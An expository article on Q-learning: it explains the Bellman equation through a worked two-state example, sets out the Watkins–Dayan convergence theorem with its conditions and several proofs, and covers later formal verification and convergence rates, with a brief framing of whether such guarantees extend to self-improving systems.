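# Q-learning's convergence theorem and whether similar guarantees hold for self-improving agents

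## Q-learning and the idea of a limit guarantee

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. It keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation and corrects one estimate after every step. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). Watkins and Dayan proved in *Q-Learning* (1992) that the estimates converge to the correct values under stated conditions. Convergence is not obvious, because each correction relies partly on the agent's other estimates, which may also be wrong.

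Watkins came to Q-learning from the study of animal behaviour. Ecologists could already work out what an animal ought to do by using dynamic programming, a family of procedures for computing the best course of action in a fully specified problem. Watkins thought it implausible that animals perform such calculations, so he looked for ways they might learn the same behaviour from experience. He recalls in his web memoir, *Reinforcement Learning*, that every parameter of the problem was given in the 1962 dynamic programming textbook he used. He asked what a small agent inside the problem could learn if it saw only one situation at a time, and how much it would need to remember.

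### The decision problem

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), here with finite sets of states and actions. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to the next state. The reward and next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each state. Comparing policies requires adding up rewards that arrive at different times, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step and about 0.35 after ten.

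The Q-value of an action in a state, under a given policy, is the expected discounted sum of rewards from taking that action once and following the policy from then on. $Q^*$ denotes the Q-values when all later choices are optimal. An agent with a correct table of $Q^*$ needs nothing else to act optimally. It can follow the "greedy" policy, which takes the action with the highest value in each state.

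A small world with two states, A and B, illustrates this numerically. In A, the agent can "stay", which gives a reward of 1 and returns it to A, or "go", which gives a reward of 0 and leads to B. In B, the only action gives a reward of 2 and returns the agent to B. Because the agent can't leave B, the experimenter puts it back in A from time to time during training. These restarts are not counted in the values. With γ = 0.9, the values are as follows.

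| State | Action | Reward | Next state | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 1 | A | 17.2 |
| A | go | 0 | B | 18 |
| B | the only action | 2 | B | 20 |

The entry for B is the sum 2 + 2(0.9) + 2(0.81) + …, which comes to 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. "Go" gives no immediate reward and puts the agent in B one step later, so its value is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The entry for "stay" is the value of staying *once* and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal action in A is "go", so the entry is 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2. An agent that stayed for ever would collect only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. "Go" beats staying for ever only when the discount factor γ exceeds one half, and staying is better when γ is below that.

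The same reasoning, written for any MDP, is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, and the maximum is over the actions available in $s'$. So the value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the average value of acting optimally from the next state.

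$Q^*$ appears on both sides of the equation. Watkins and Dayan remark that the version of this equation for states "might look circular" but is nevertheless well defined. The reason becomes clear if the right-hand side is read as an operation, called the Bellman optimality operator, that turns any table of guesses into a new table. If the entries of two tables differ by at most *d*, the entries of the output tables differ by at most γ*d*, because the rewards are the same in both calculations and cancel, and γ multiplies everything that remains. A map that brings any two points closer by a constant factor is a contraction. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that the operator therefore leaves exactly one table unchanged, its fixed point, and that applying it repeatedly leads to that table from any starting table. For the Bellman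 operator, the fixed point is $Q^*$.

When the rewards and probabilities are known, one can therefore compute $Q^*$ by starting from zeros and applying the operator over and over, a procedure called value iteration. In the two-state world it runs like this:

| Sweep | stay | go | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 10 | 10.23 | 11.03 | 13.03 |
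| 50 | 17.10 | 17.90 | 19.90 |

The greedy choice in A is wrong for the first two sweeps. It is right from the third sweep onward, although the entry for "go" is still less than a fifth of its true value at that point. The greedy choice depends only on the order of the entries, which can be right long before their values are accurate.

### The Q-learning update

Value iteration needs the reward function and the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without both and uses experience in their place. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. It then changes a single entry of its table:

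$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b) \,\right]$$

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the bracketed quantity, which is called the target. At 0 the entry stays where it is, and at 1 it becomes the target. The target combines the reward $r$, which the agent observes, with the discounted maximum, which is based on the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it has just reached. Watkins and Dayan describe this maximum as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from there. Using one's own estimates in place of the true values is called bootstrapping, and Q-learning does it only in this term.

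A few updates in the two-state world show how Q-learning works, starting from a table of zeros with α = 0.5. The agent first tries "go". The reward is 0 and the entry for B is 0, so the target is 0 and the table does not change, even though "go" is an excellent action. In B the agent collects 2, and the entry for B rises to 1. Another step in B has the target 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9, which raises the entry to 1.95. After a restart the agent tries "go" again. The target is now 0.9 × 1.95, about 1.76, so the entry for "go" rises to about 0.88. The reward in B has raised the value of the action that leads there. All the targets were far too low (the right one for "go" is 18), but for each entry the second target was closer than the first.

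The maximum also lets an agent learn about optimal behaviour while acting at random, because the target uses the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever action the agent actually takes there. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning that the policy it learns about can differ from the policy that generates the data. An on-policy method learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory mistakes.

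### What a convergence guarantee can claim

"The algorithm converges" can mean several quite different things, and the most important distinction is between settling down and reaching the optimum.

In the two-state world, Q-learning can converge without finding the best policy. A Q-learner might start with a table of zeros, always act greedily, and break the first tie in favour of "stay". The entry for "stay" rises to 0.5 while the entry for "go" remains 0, so the agent keeps staying and never tries "go". With α = 0.5, each update turns the entry *q* for "stay" into 0.95*q* + 0.5, and the sequence converges to 10. Learning appears to have succeeded, because the values and the policy have both settled, and 10 is the correct value of staying for ever. But the agent earns 10 from A where 18 is available, and further training will not change that. The uniqueness of $Q^*$ doesn't prevent this,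 because the table does not solve the Bellman equation and the agent never updates the entries where the equation fails.

Watkins uses a milder example of the same problem in his teaching. He shows a half-finished run of Q-learning on a 500 by 500 grid, where the agent takes a random action 10% of the time and its initial values are below the true ones. A map of its visits shows what he calls "path habits", suboptimal routes that the agent keeps using. Initial values that are too high would fix this on a small grid, but they cause a degree of exploration that he calls pathological and that is undesirable in a larger state space. He concludes that reinforcement learning provides only half an algorithm, and that the other half is the control of exploration. The convergence theorem assumes sufficient exploration, since it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

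If rewards or transitions are random, two runs of the same learner produce different tables, so we have to specify which runs a convergence theorem covers. Convergence with probability 1, or almost sure convergence, means that the runs on which the estimates fail to reach the limit have total probability zero. Convergence in expectation concerns only the average over many runs, which can converge even if no single run does. For example, if B pays 0 or 4 on the toss of a fair coin instead of a steady 2, and α stays at 0.5, the average estimate for B over many runs tends to the correct value of 20, but the estimate in any one run keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of roughly 3.2. This matters to someone with one robot, who depends on a single run. Watkins recalls that Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, contacted him to point out that the proof sketched in Watkins's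 thesis did not establish convergence with probability 1. Their joint paper corrected this.

Another kind of guarantee is steady improvement, which means that each version is at least as good as the one before. Policy iteration, a method related to value iteration that evaluates a whole policy before changing it, has this property, but Q-learning does not. Suppose the table holds 1 for "go" and 0 for everything else, so that the greedy policy is already optimal. Two trials of "stay" with α = 0.5 raise the entry for "stay" to 0.95 and then to 1.425. The greedy policy then switches to "stay", and its worth from A falls from 18 to 10, even though both updates used correct data and followed the rule exactly. Even steady improvement does not guarantee a good final result. A system whose performance runs 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on gets better every time but never passes 10.

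None of these guarantees limits how long convergence takes. A statement about the limit is compatible with any behaviour over the first billion steps. A finite-time bound is more useful in practice, because it caps the error after a given amount of work. For value iteration with rewards between 0 and 1 and a sensible starting table, Belomestny and colleagues show that no entry is off by more than γ^*k*/(1 − γ) after *k* sweeps. The rewards in the two-state world go up to 2, which doubles the bound to 20 × 0.9^*k*, and the error in the entry for B equals this bound exactly. It takes 51 sweeps to bring the error below 0.1. Belomestny and colleagues also show that if every entry is within ε of the truth, the greedy policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in value, so at γ = 0.9 an error of 0.1 in the table could mean a loss of up to 2. *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning* (Szepesvári, 1997)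 derives an asymptotic rate, which is more informative than a bare limit but less so than a finite-time bound. It describes how fast the error eventually shrinks as the number of steps grows, without bounding the error at any particular step.

### The general form of the question

Q-learning is one case of a broader pattern. Write *x*(*t*) for a system at round *t*, and suppose that each version arises from the last:

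$$x(t+1) = F\big(x(t),\, w(t)\big)$$

where *F* is an improvement step and *w*(*t*) is whatever enters from outside in that round, such as observations, rewards or random draws. The pattern counts as a self-improvement process when *x*(*t*) itself carries out part of the step or judges its result. In Q-learning *x*(*t*) is the table. It judges, because the target contains the table's own maximum. If the agent also picks its actions by consulting the table, then *x*(*t*) has a hand in *w*(*t*) as well, and that second loop is what trapped the greedy learner at 10. A game program that trains against copies of itself fits the pattern. So does a language model trained on text that it wrote, or a program that edits its own source code.

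Two questions then apply to any such process: when does the sequence *x*(0), *x*(1), *x*(2), … have a limit, and when is the limit good? The first can be easy to answer. A system that rejects every proposed change converges immediately. Many designs include a gate, a test that decides whether to accept a change. If the gate admits only changes that raise some bounded score, the scores must converge, because a rising sequence with a ceiling has a limit. This argument does not show that the limit is near the ceiling, or that the score tracks the quality the designers wanted, for which it is usually only a proxy.

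The second question needs a standard of "good" that the system does not set for itself. An MDP supplies one, the expected discounted reward, and the Q-learning target includes a fresh reward sample at every update. The target also includes the agent's own value estimate, but γ scales it down each time, so errors in the estimate can fade. The step *F* that updates the table also stays the same throughout. A system that can rewrite its own improvement procedure has no such fixed step, because *x*(*t*) then includes the rule that will produce *x*(*t*+1).

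## The convergence theorem, its conditions and its proof

The theorem that Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 concerns a finite MDP, a discount factor γ below 1, and a table with one entry for each state and action. Number the agent's steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $n^i(s,a)$ be the number of the step on which the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ for the $i$-th time. Suppose that every reward lies between −*R* and *R* for some fixed *R*, that every step size satisfies $0 \le \alpha_n < 1$, and that for every state and action

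$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \alpha_{n^i(s,a)} = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \big[\alpha_{n^i(s,a)}\big]^2 < \infty .$$

Then, with probability 1, $Q_n(s,a)$ tends to $Q^*(s,a)$ for every state and action as $n$ grows.

The starting table may hold any values. The sums run only over the steps on which the agent tries a given pair, so a pair tried only finitely many times violates the condition that its step sizes sum to infinity. The agent must therefore try every pair infinitely often. A step size of 1/(*i* + 1) on the *i*-th visit satisfies both conditions, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without bound while the squares add up to about 0.64. A step can begin in a different state from the one where the last step ended, so the theorem allows the restarts in the two-state world.

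Watkins submitted the thesis with the sketched proof in May 1989, while he was working for Philips, and left at the end of that year to work for hedge funds in London. He recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that he then gave up active research in the field for a few years, apart from the paper with Dayan that repaired the proof. Two more proofs followed almost immediately. Tsitsiklis's proof, in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994), is the easier of the two to follow and covers more cases.

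### The proof in four steps

The proof starts from value iteration, which uses exact averages and updates every entry at once, and then shows that Q-learning converges without doing either.

The only awkward part of the Bellman operator is the maximum, and a small inequality deals with it. For any two lists of numbers $f$ and $g$ of the same length,

$$|\max f - \max g| \le \max |f-g| .$$

To see why, suppose that $f$ has the larger maximum and reaches it at position $b$. Since $\max g$ is at least $g(b)$, the two maxima differ by at most $f(b) - g(b)$, which is one of the differences on the right. For instance, the maxima of the lists (17.2, 18) and (1, 0) differ by 17, and their entries differ by 16.2 and 18.

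Now write $T$ for the Bellman optimality operator and $\|Q-Q'\|$ for the largest difference between the entries of two tables. The rewards cancel, which leaves

$$|(TQ)(s,a) - (TQ')(s,a)| \le \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b |Q(s',b) - Q'(s',b)| \le \gamma \,\|Q-Q'\| .$$

The last inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. Because $T$ leaves $Q^*$ unchanged, setting $Q' = Q^*$ shows that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The errors in the two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero, are as follows.

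| Sweep | Error in "stay" | Error in "go" | Error in B | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 14.49 | 14.58 | 14.58 | 14.58 |

The largest error falls by a tenth with each sweep. The error in "go" does not fall in the first sweep, because its target uses the entry for B, which is still 0. So the contraction guarantees that the largest error shrinks, but the error in any other entry can stay the same or even grow for a while.

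Q-learning has no access to the average over next states and uses a single draw instead. Let $w$ be the difference between the target the agent actually gets and the expected target. The update then reads

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[(TQ_{\text{old}})(s,a) + w\big].$$

Whatever has happened so far, $w$ has mean zero, because the reward and the next state come from the same probabilities that define $T$. The sampled targets therefore average to the result of applying $T$ to the current table, which may be far from $Q^*$.

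This works because Q-learning stores values for actions. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, point out that the maximum (a minimum in their version, which uses costs) is then inside the average, so a single draw gives an unbiased estimate. If the agent stored only state values, it would have to take the maximum of several averages, and the maximum of noisy samples is biased upward. For example, if two actions each pay +1 or −1 on a fair coin flip, both are worth 0, but the larger of two payments, one sampled from each action, averages +0.5.

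To see what happens to the noise, follow it by itself. It accumulates by the rule $W_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)W_{\text{old}} + \alpha w$, so if each $w$ has variance at most σ², the variance $v$ of the accumulated noise obeys

$$v_{\text{new}} \le (1-\alpha)^2\, v_{\text{old}} + \alpha^2\sigma^2 .$$

The factor $(1-\alpha)^2$ shrinks the existing variance, and removes all of it in the limit only if the step sizes sum to infinity. The term $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ adds new variance, and the total added is finite if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Under both conditions, the variance goes to zero. A standard result of probability theory strengthens this to convergence with probability 1. With α = 1/*k* on the *k*-th draw, $W$ is the average of the draws. If each draw from B is 0 or 4 with equal probability, the average of 10,000 draws has a standard deviation of 0.02.

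The proof must also handle the order of the updates, because Q-learning changes one entry at a time, perhaps a thousand times in a row, while the others are out of date. Tsitsiklis does this with a series of nested boxes around $Q^*$. Suppose that from some time on, every entry is within a distance *D* of its true value. By the contraction, every expected target is then within γ*D* of the true value. Each further update moves an entry toward that smaller range, and because the entry's step sizes add up to infinity, the updates eventually bring it arbitrarily close to the range, apart from the remaining noise. The noise also shrinks and eventually stays below any given fraction of *D*. So for any small ε > 0 with γ(1 + 2ε) < 1, the error in each entry eventually falls below γ(1 + 2ε)*D* and stays there. Because there are finitely many entries, all of them are inside this smaller box after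 some finite time, and the argument repeats with the smaller box in place of the larger.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the boxes around $Q^*$ in the two-state world have half-widths 20, 18.36, 16.85, 15.47 and so on, a little wider than the errors of value iteration. The order and relative frequency of the agent's visits to the pairs affect only when the table enters each box, even if the agent visits one pair a million times as often as another.

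The argument needs a starting box. This is easy to find when the rewards are bounded by *R* in absolute value, because a table whose entries lie within *R*/(1 − γ) of zero stays within that range. The largest possible target is *R* + γ*R*/(1 − γ), which equals *R*/(1 − γ). For unbounded rewards, Tsitsiklis uses a separate theorem to show that the table's entries stay bounded.

### The original proof and its card game

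Watkins and Dayan had instead built an artificial MDP, the action-replay process, from the agent's own records. They explain it as a card game. Each card records one step of experience, with its state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked in order with the latest on top, and a card at the bottom lists the starting values. From a state *s*, the player chooses an action *a* and searches down from the top for a card with that state and action. On finding one, the player tosses a coin that comes up heads with probability equal to the card's step size. After heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below that one. After tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. If the search reaches the bottom card, the game ends and the player receives the starting value for *s* and *a*.

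The four Q-learning updates from the two-state example form a deck. Card 1 records "go" with reward 0, cards 2 and 3 record the reward of 2 in B, and card 4 records "go" again. All the coins are fair and the starting values are 0. A player in B with two cards left gets 2 with probability one half and otherwise nothing, so the position is worth 1. With three cards left, heads gives 2 + 0.9 × 1 and tails gives 1, which averages 1.95. From A with all four cards, heads on "go" gives 0.9 × 1.95, while tails leads to card 1 and then to starting values of 0, so "go" is worth about 0.88 on average. These last two values are the entries that Q-learning held after the four updates.

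The two match because putting a new card on top of the deck has the same effect as the Q-learning update. With probability 1 − α it leaves the old game in place, and with probability α it replaces that game with the new reward plus γ times the best value available from the next state. So at every moment the table holds the exact optimal values for an artificial world built from the agent's past experience. The rest of the proof shows that this artificial world comes to resemble the real one.

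The probability that a search for *s* and *a* goes all the way to the bottom is the product of the factors (1 − α) on the matching cards, and it tends to zero exactly when the step sizes add up to infinity. The starting guesses then have no influence in the limit. Because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, the weighted averages over the cards converge to the true mean rewards and transition probabilities. Discounting means that only a finite number of moves, say *m*, matters appreciably, and a player who starts high enough in the deck can make *m* moves without reaching the early, unrepresentative cards. Watkins and Dayan show that small errors in the probabilities and rewards then produce an error in value that grows at most with the square of *m*, so it can be made as small as one likes.

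They also consider an agent that puts used cards back into the deck. This agent needs less new experience, but its estimates depend on the sample it has already collected. Suppose B gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the agent stops acting after rewards of 4, 4, 4 and 0. If it replays these four cards forever, its estimate for B tends to 30. The true value is 20, and only new data from the world can correct the error.

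### The proofs from stochastic approximation

Jaakkola and colleagues objected that the card game is a construction particular to Q-learning and hides its connection with stochastic approximation, the theory of finding a root or fixed point from noisy samples with ever smaller steps. They proved a general theorem about errors Δ that follow the rule

$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_{\text{old}} + \alpha F .$$

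The errors converge to zero with probability 1 if there are finitely many of them, the step sizes meet the two sum conditions, the expected value of $F$ is at most γ times the largest current error for some γ < 1, and the variance of $F$ grows no faster than the square of that error. For Q-learning, Δ is $Q - Q^*$, and the contraction gives the bound on the expected value of $F$. The theorem also covers TD(λ), a family of methods that predict future rewards under a fixed policy.

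Jaakkola and colleagues state that the theorem requires knowing something about the solution beforehand. Δ is the distance to $Q^*$, and $Q^*$ was already known from Bellman's equation to exist and be unique. This requirement matters for other learning loops because Δ cannot be defined for a self-improvement process with no known fixed point.

The existing theory of stochastic approximation was not enough for Q-learning, because its standard method relied on a smooth measure of distance, such as Euclidean length, that shrinks on average. The Bellman operator can increase the Euclidean length of the errors. If the table for the two-state world is correct except that the entry for B is 10 too high, one sweep leaves an error of 9 in B and creates an error of 9 in "go". The largest error falls from 10 to 9, but the Euclidean length of the errors rises from 10 to about 12.7. Both new proofs therefore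 extended the theory to the largest-error measure.

Tsitsiklis also found that the 1992 proof relies on a restriction missing from the theorem's statement. He writes that the proof implicitly treats the step sizes for each pair as fixed in advance. Because a step size of zero leaves an entry unchanged, fixing the step sizes also fixes when the agent tries each action. This is a serious restriction because it excludes any agent that explores based on what it has learned so far, as almost every practical Q-learner does. Tsitsiklis's own theorem lets the choice of entry and the step size depend on the whole past, but not on the outcome of the current step.

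That last condition is easy to violate. Suppose B again gives a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and the learner takes steps twice as large after a 4 as after a 0. The step sizes can still satisfy both sum conditions, but each 4 now counts double, so the estimate converges to 26.7 instead of 20. A learner that filters its experience after seeing the outcomes has the same problem.

The card-game proof can also cover an agent whose exploration depends on its experience. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, restate the proof with random visiting times and use only one outside result, a theorem on averaging. They state that theorem with conditions that are too weak, requiring only that the samples be bounded and share the same mean. If every sample were a copy of a single coin toss, the average would converge to the result of that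 toss, not to the mean. The theorem should also require each sample to have that mean *given the past*. Samples in an MDP meet this condition, so its omission from the quoted theorem doesn't affect the paper's conclusion.

Researchers still use the 1990s method to prove that new variants converge. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) replaces the Bellman operator with one that penalises variable rewards. It proves convergence by showing that the new operator has a unique fixed point and that the updates satisfy the conditions of a stochastic approximation theorem. It cites Jaakkola et al. and Tsitsiklis for the step from updating all entries at once to updating one at a time.

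### What each condition does

The nested-box argument requires a separate table entry for each state and action, so that updating one entry doesn't change the others. If the values come from a formula with fewer adjustable numbers, correcting the value of "stay" can push the value of "go" out of a box it had already entered. Watkins and Dayan note that the thesis showed that Q-learning may not converge correctly in this case.

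The greedy learner that tries "stay" first shows why infinitely many visits are necessary. Its step sizes for "go" add up to zero, so the error of 18 in that entry never shrinks. In the card game, its deck contains no card for "go", so the search always ends at the starting value. A large finite number of trials is not enough either, and Watkins and Dayan observe that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker condition. Suppose one action gives a reward of 4 or 0 with equal probability, and another always gives 1. In about one run in a thousand, the first action gives ten zeros in a row, and an agent that gives up on an action after ten zeros is then wrong forever. Any other finite limit leaves some probability of the same mistake, so the agent cannot converge with probability 1.

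The usual remedy is to have the agent take a random action a fixed fraction of the time. If the agent can get from every state to every other, this ensures that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. Otherwise, someone has to reset the agent, as the experimenter does in the two-state world. An agent that gets only one run can't be reset after an irreversible mistake.

Infinitely many visits are not enough if the step sizes shrink too fast. If the step size on the *i*-th visit is 1/(*i* + 1)², the step sizes sum to only about 0.64. In the two-state world with its steady reward of 2, the estimate for B then rises from 0 and levels off at about 1.26, although the true value is 20. This example has no noise, so the error comes from the step sizes alone.

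The same failure can arise less obviously when the step size depends on the time rather than the number of visits. Suppose the step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), and the agent tries some action at time *t* with probability 1/*t*, independently of everything else. It will try that action infinitely often, but the step sizes on those occasions add up to only 1 on average, so the starting value always keeps some weight.

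Early work avoided this by counting the visits to each pair. Practitioners seldom keep such counts, and for discounted problems they do not need them if the agent visits every pair at a steady rate. *Achieving $\varepsilon^{-2}$ Dependence for Average-Reward Q-Learning with a New Contraction Principle* (2026) studies problems with no discount factor, where the aim is the highest long-run reward per step. In that setting, step sizes must be scaled by visit counts to reach the correct values.

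The requirement that the squared step sizes have a finite sum rules out constant steps, which cause lasting fluctuations. Constant steps are still useful for getting a good table by a deadline. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2026) proves that a small enough constant step gives any chosen accuracy, with high probability, at a sufficiently late time fixed in advance. The condition on the squares is also stricter than necessary, because bounded noise still averages out with step sizes of 1/√*k*, whose squares have an infinite sum.

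Bounded rewards limit the noise. Tsitsiklis relaxes this condition to rewards of finite variance, which allows normally distributed rewards, for example. Some restriction is still needed, because a reward with an infinite mean leaves no $Q^*$ to converge to. One such reward equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The average of its samples typically grows with the logarithm of their number, to about 10 after a thousand draws and 20 after a million.

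The world's probabilities must also stay the same throughout. Shrinking steps make a learner less and less able to follow a change. Suppose each step size is 1/*i* on the *i*-th visit and the reward in B changes after a thousand visits. The old targets still have half the weight after another thousand visits, and their weight takes 99,000 visits after the change to fall to 1%. A second learner in the same world causes this kind of change continually, because its behaviour shifts as it learns and this changes the probabilities that the first learner faces.

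Without discounting, Q-learning can keep a wrong estimate forever. Suppose a single state has two actions. "Wait" gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to the same state, and "exit" gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. With γ = 1, the Bellman equation for "wait" sets its value equal to the larger of itself and 1, so every number from 1 upward is a solution. If the agent starts with a value of 5 for "wait", every target for that action is also 5, and the estimate never changes however often the agent tries both actions. Its greedy policy is to wait forever and earn nothing. With γ = 0.9, the first target is 4.5, and the estimate falls toward the correct value of 0.9.

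Watkins and Dayan also extend their theorem to the undiscounted case, γ = 1, when every policy eventually reaches a goal state. If the agent has a probability of at least *p* of finishing within *u* steps from any state, its total reward cannot exceed *uR*/*p*, and this bound replaces *R*/(1 − γ). Tsitsiklis requires only one policy that is sure to finish, provided that every policy that might go on forever has an infinite expected cost from some state. In the example, a penalty of 0.1 for each wait meets this requirement. The false value of 5 then gives a target of 4.9, and the entry gradually falls to 0.9. Tsitsiklis still had to assume or prove separately that the table stays bounded, and he left open whether this extra condition was necessary.

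### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that the table converges, but not that the agent collects more reward. An agent that always chooses its action in A by coin toss satisfies every condition, and its table converges to $Q^*$. Its behaviour is worth 17.3 from A, rather than 18, however accurate the table becomes. To benefit from the table, the agent must eventually act on what it has learned, while exploring enough to try every action in every state infinitely often. The proof also sets no limit on how long convergence takes, since the table can enter each box arbitrarily late.

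The theorem also does not cover states that the table does not distinguish. Suppose two rooms look the same to the agent, and pressing a button gives a reward of 1 in one room and 0 in the other. The agent keeps a single entry for pressing the button, and if it ignores later rewards (γ = 0), the entry tends to the fraction of its presses that happen in the room with the reward. The limit therefore depends on the agent's behavior as well as on the environment. The problem is worse for a state that never occurred in training, because a table provides no way to infer its value from similar states.

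### Machine-checked proofs

Published convergence proofs in this field have contained errors, which is one reason to have a computer check them line by line. Zhang (2025) lists several cases in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, including a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum withdrew a major result and a standard textbook whose second edition repaired a major gap in the first. Theorems can also lose conditions as people repeat them. Yang reports in *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* that a widely cited theorem is false as commonly retold. The theorem concerns actor-critic learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates their value. The retellings omit a boundedness assumption, without which the learning can diverge.

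The first formal proofs dealt with the parts that involve no sampling. *CertRL* (2020) verified the convergence of value iteration and policy iteration in Coq, a program that checks proofs. *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem* (2022) added Dvoretzky's theorem, which Jaakkola and colleagues had built on. In a later thesis, Mark Chevallier formalised the same theorem in another system and described a formal proof of Q-learning's convergence as very close. Zhang disagrees, because when step sizes depend on time rather than on a visit count, one must also prove that the steps for each state-action pair add up to infinity with probability 1. That requires a full formal treatment of the agent's random path.

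Zhang supplied that treatment in Lean 4, another proof checker. His theorem covers a finite MDP and an agent that follows one fixed policy along a single continuous path. Every state-action pair must be reachable from every other, and the sequence of pairs must not be locked into a regular cycle. The step size at time *t* is 1/(*t* + 2)^ν, with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1. Lean has checked the proof that Q-learning converges to $Q^*$ with probability 1 under these conditions. A companion theorem allows any step sizes that satisfy the two sum conditions, but assumes that the samples are independent.

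These conditions are narrower than those of 1992. For example, the theorem for a single path does not cover the two-state world with restarts, because the agent cannot leave B by itself. The lower limit of 2/3 comes from the method of proof. Successive samples along a path are correlated, so Zhang groups them into blocks. Each block must be long enough for the correlation to fade but short enough that the table changes little within it. The step sizes must be chosen so that both are possible.

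He also avoids the nested boxes by replacing the largest error with a smooth approximation to it, the *p*-norm, which adds up the *p*-th powers of the errors and takes the *p*-th root. For large *p* the largest error dominates the sum, and the older methods based on a smooth measure of distance work again. With three table entries, each updated a third of the time, and γ = 0.9, *p* must be at least 33.

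The formal proof's most important limitation is that it assumes a fixed policy. Zhang expects that extending it to an agent that chooses its actions from its table would need major changes to his framework. For such an agent, the guarantee still rests on proofs that people have checked by hand, beginning with Tsitsiklis's.

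## How long convergence takes

Q-learning can satisfy every condition of the convergence theorem and still be far too slow to use. The smallest example is a world with one state, one action and a reward of zero. The correct value is 0, there is no noise, and the agent has nothing to explore. Suppose that the estimate starts at 1 and that the *n*-th update uses the step size 1/*n*. (The theorem requires steps below 1, so strictly they should start at 1/2, which hardly changes the numbers.) The target is γ times the current estimate, so

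$$Q_n = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)Q_{n-1} + \frac1n\,\gamma\, Q_{n-1} = \Big(1-\frac{1-\gamma}{n}\Big)Q_{n-1}.$$

The logarithm of each factor is about −(1 − γ)/*n*, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* grows like the natural logarithm of *n*, so the error after *n* updates is roughly $n^{-(1-\gamma)}$. With γ = 0.9 this is $n^{-0.1}$, and a tenfold reduction takes about 10¹⁰ updates, or ten seconds at a billion updates per second. Reducing the error by another factor of ten would take about 3,000 years at that rate. With γ = 0.99, the first tenfold reduction takes about 10¹⁰⁰ updates, or 10⁹¹ seconds.

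With step sizes of 1/*n*, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets so far. Averaging removes noise well, but the targets in Q-learning improve as the table improves, and a plain average weights the poor early ones as heavily as the latest. To reduce the error tenfold, the step sizes have to add up to about 2.3/(1 − γ), which is 23 when γ = 0.9. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … needs billions of terms to reach 23, while larger steps reach it much sooner.

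| Step size at update *n* | Updates for a tenfold reduction, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/*n* | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 1/*n*^0.8 | 4,900 | 230 million |
| 1/(1 + (1 − γ)*n*) | 90 | 900 |
| 0.1 throughout | 230 | 2,300 |

The step in the third row also eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but it starts shrinking later when γ is closer to 1. In this example, successive factors cancel, leaving an error of exactly 1/(1 + (1 − γ)*n*). *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (Wainwright, 2019) derives explicit error bounds for Q-learning with steps of this kind. Setting these steps requires only γ, which the user chooses.

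### Bounds on the error

With noise and several states, Q-learning's error has two sources, which Szepesvári separated by comparing Q-learning with an imaginary learner that uses the true $Q^*$ in its targets. That learner only has to average out noise, and its error falls like $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$ after *t* steps. The rest of Q-learning's error comes from bootstrapping and falls like $t^{-R(1-\gamma)}$, where *R* is the frequency of the least visited state-action pair divided by that of the most visited. The slower of the two rates determines the overall rate.

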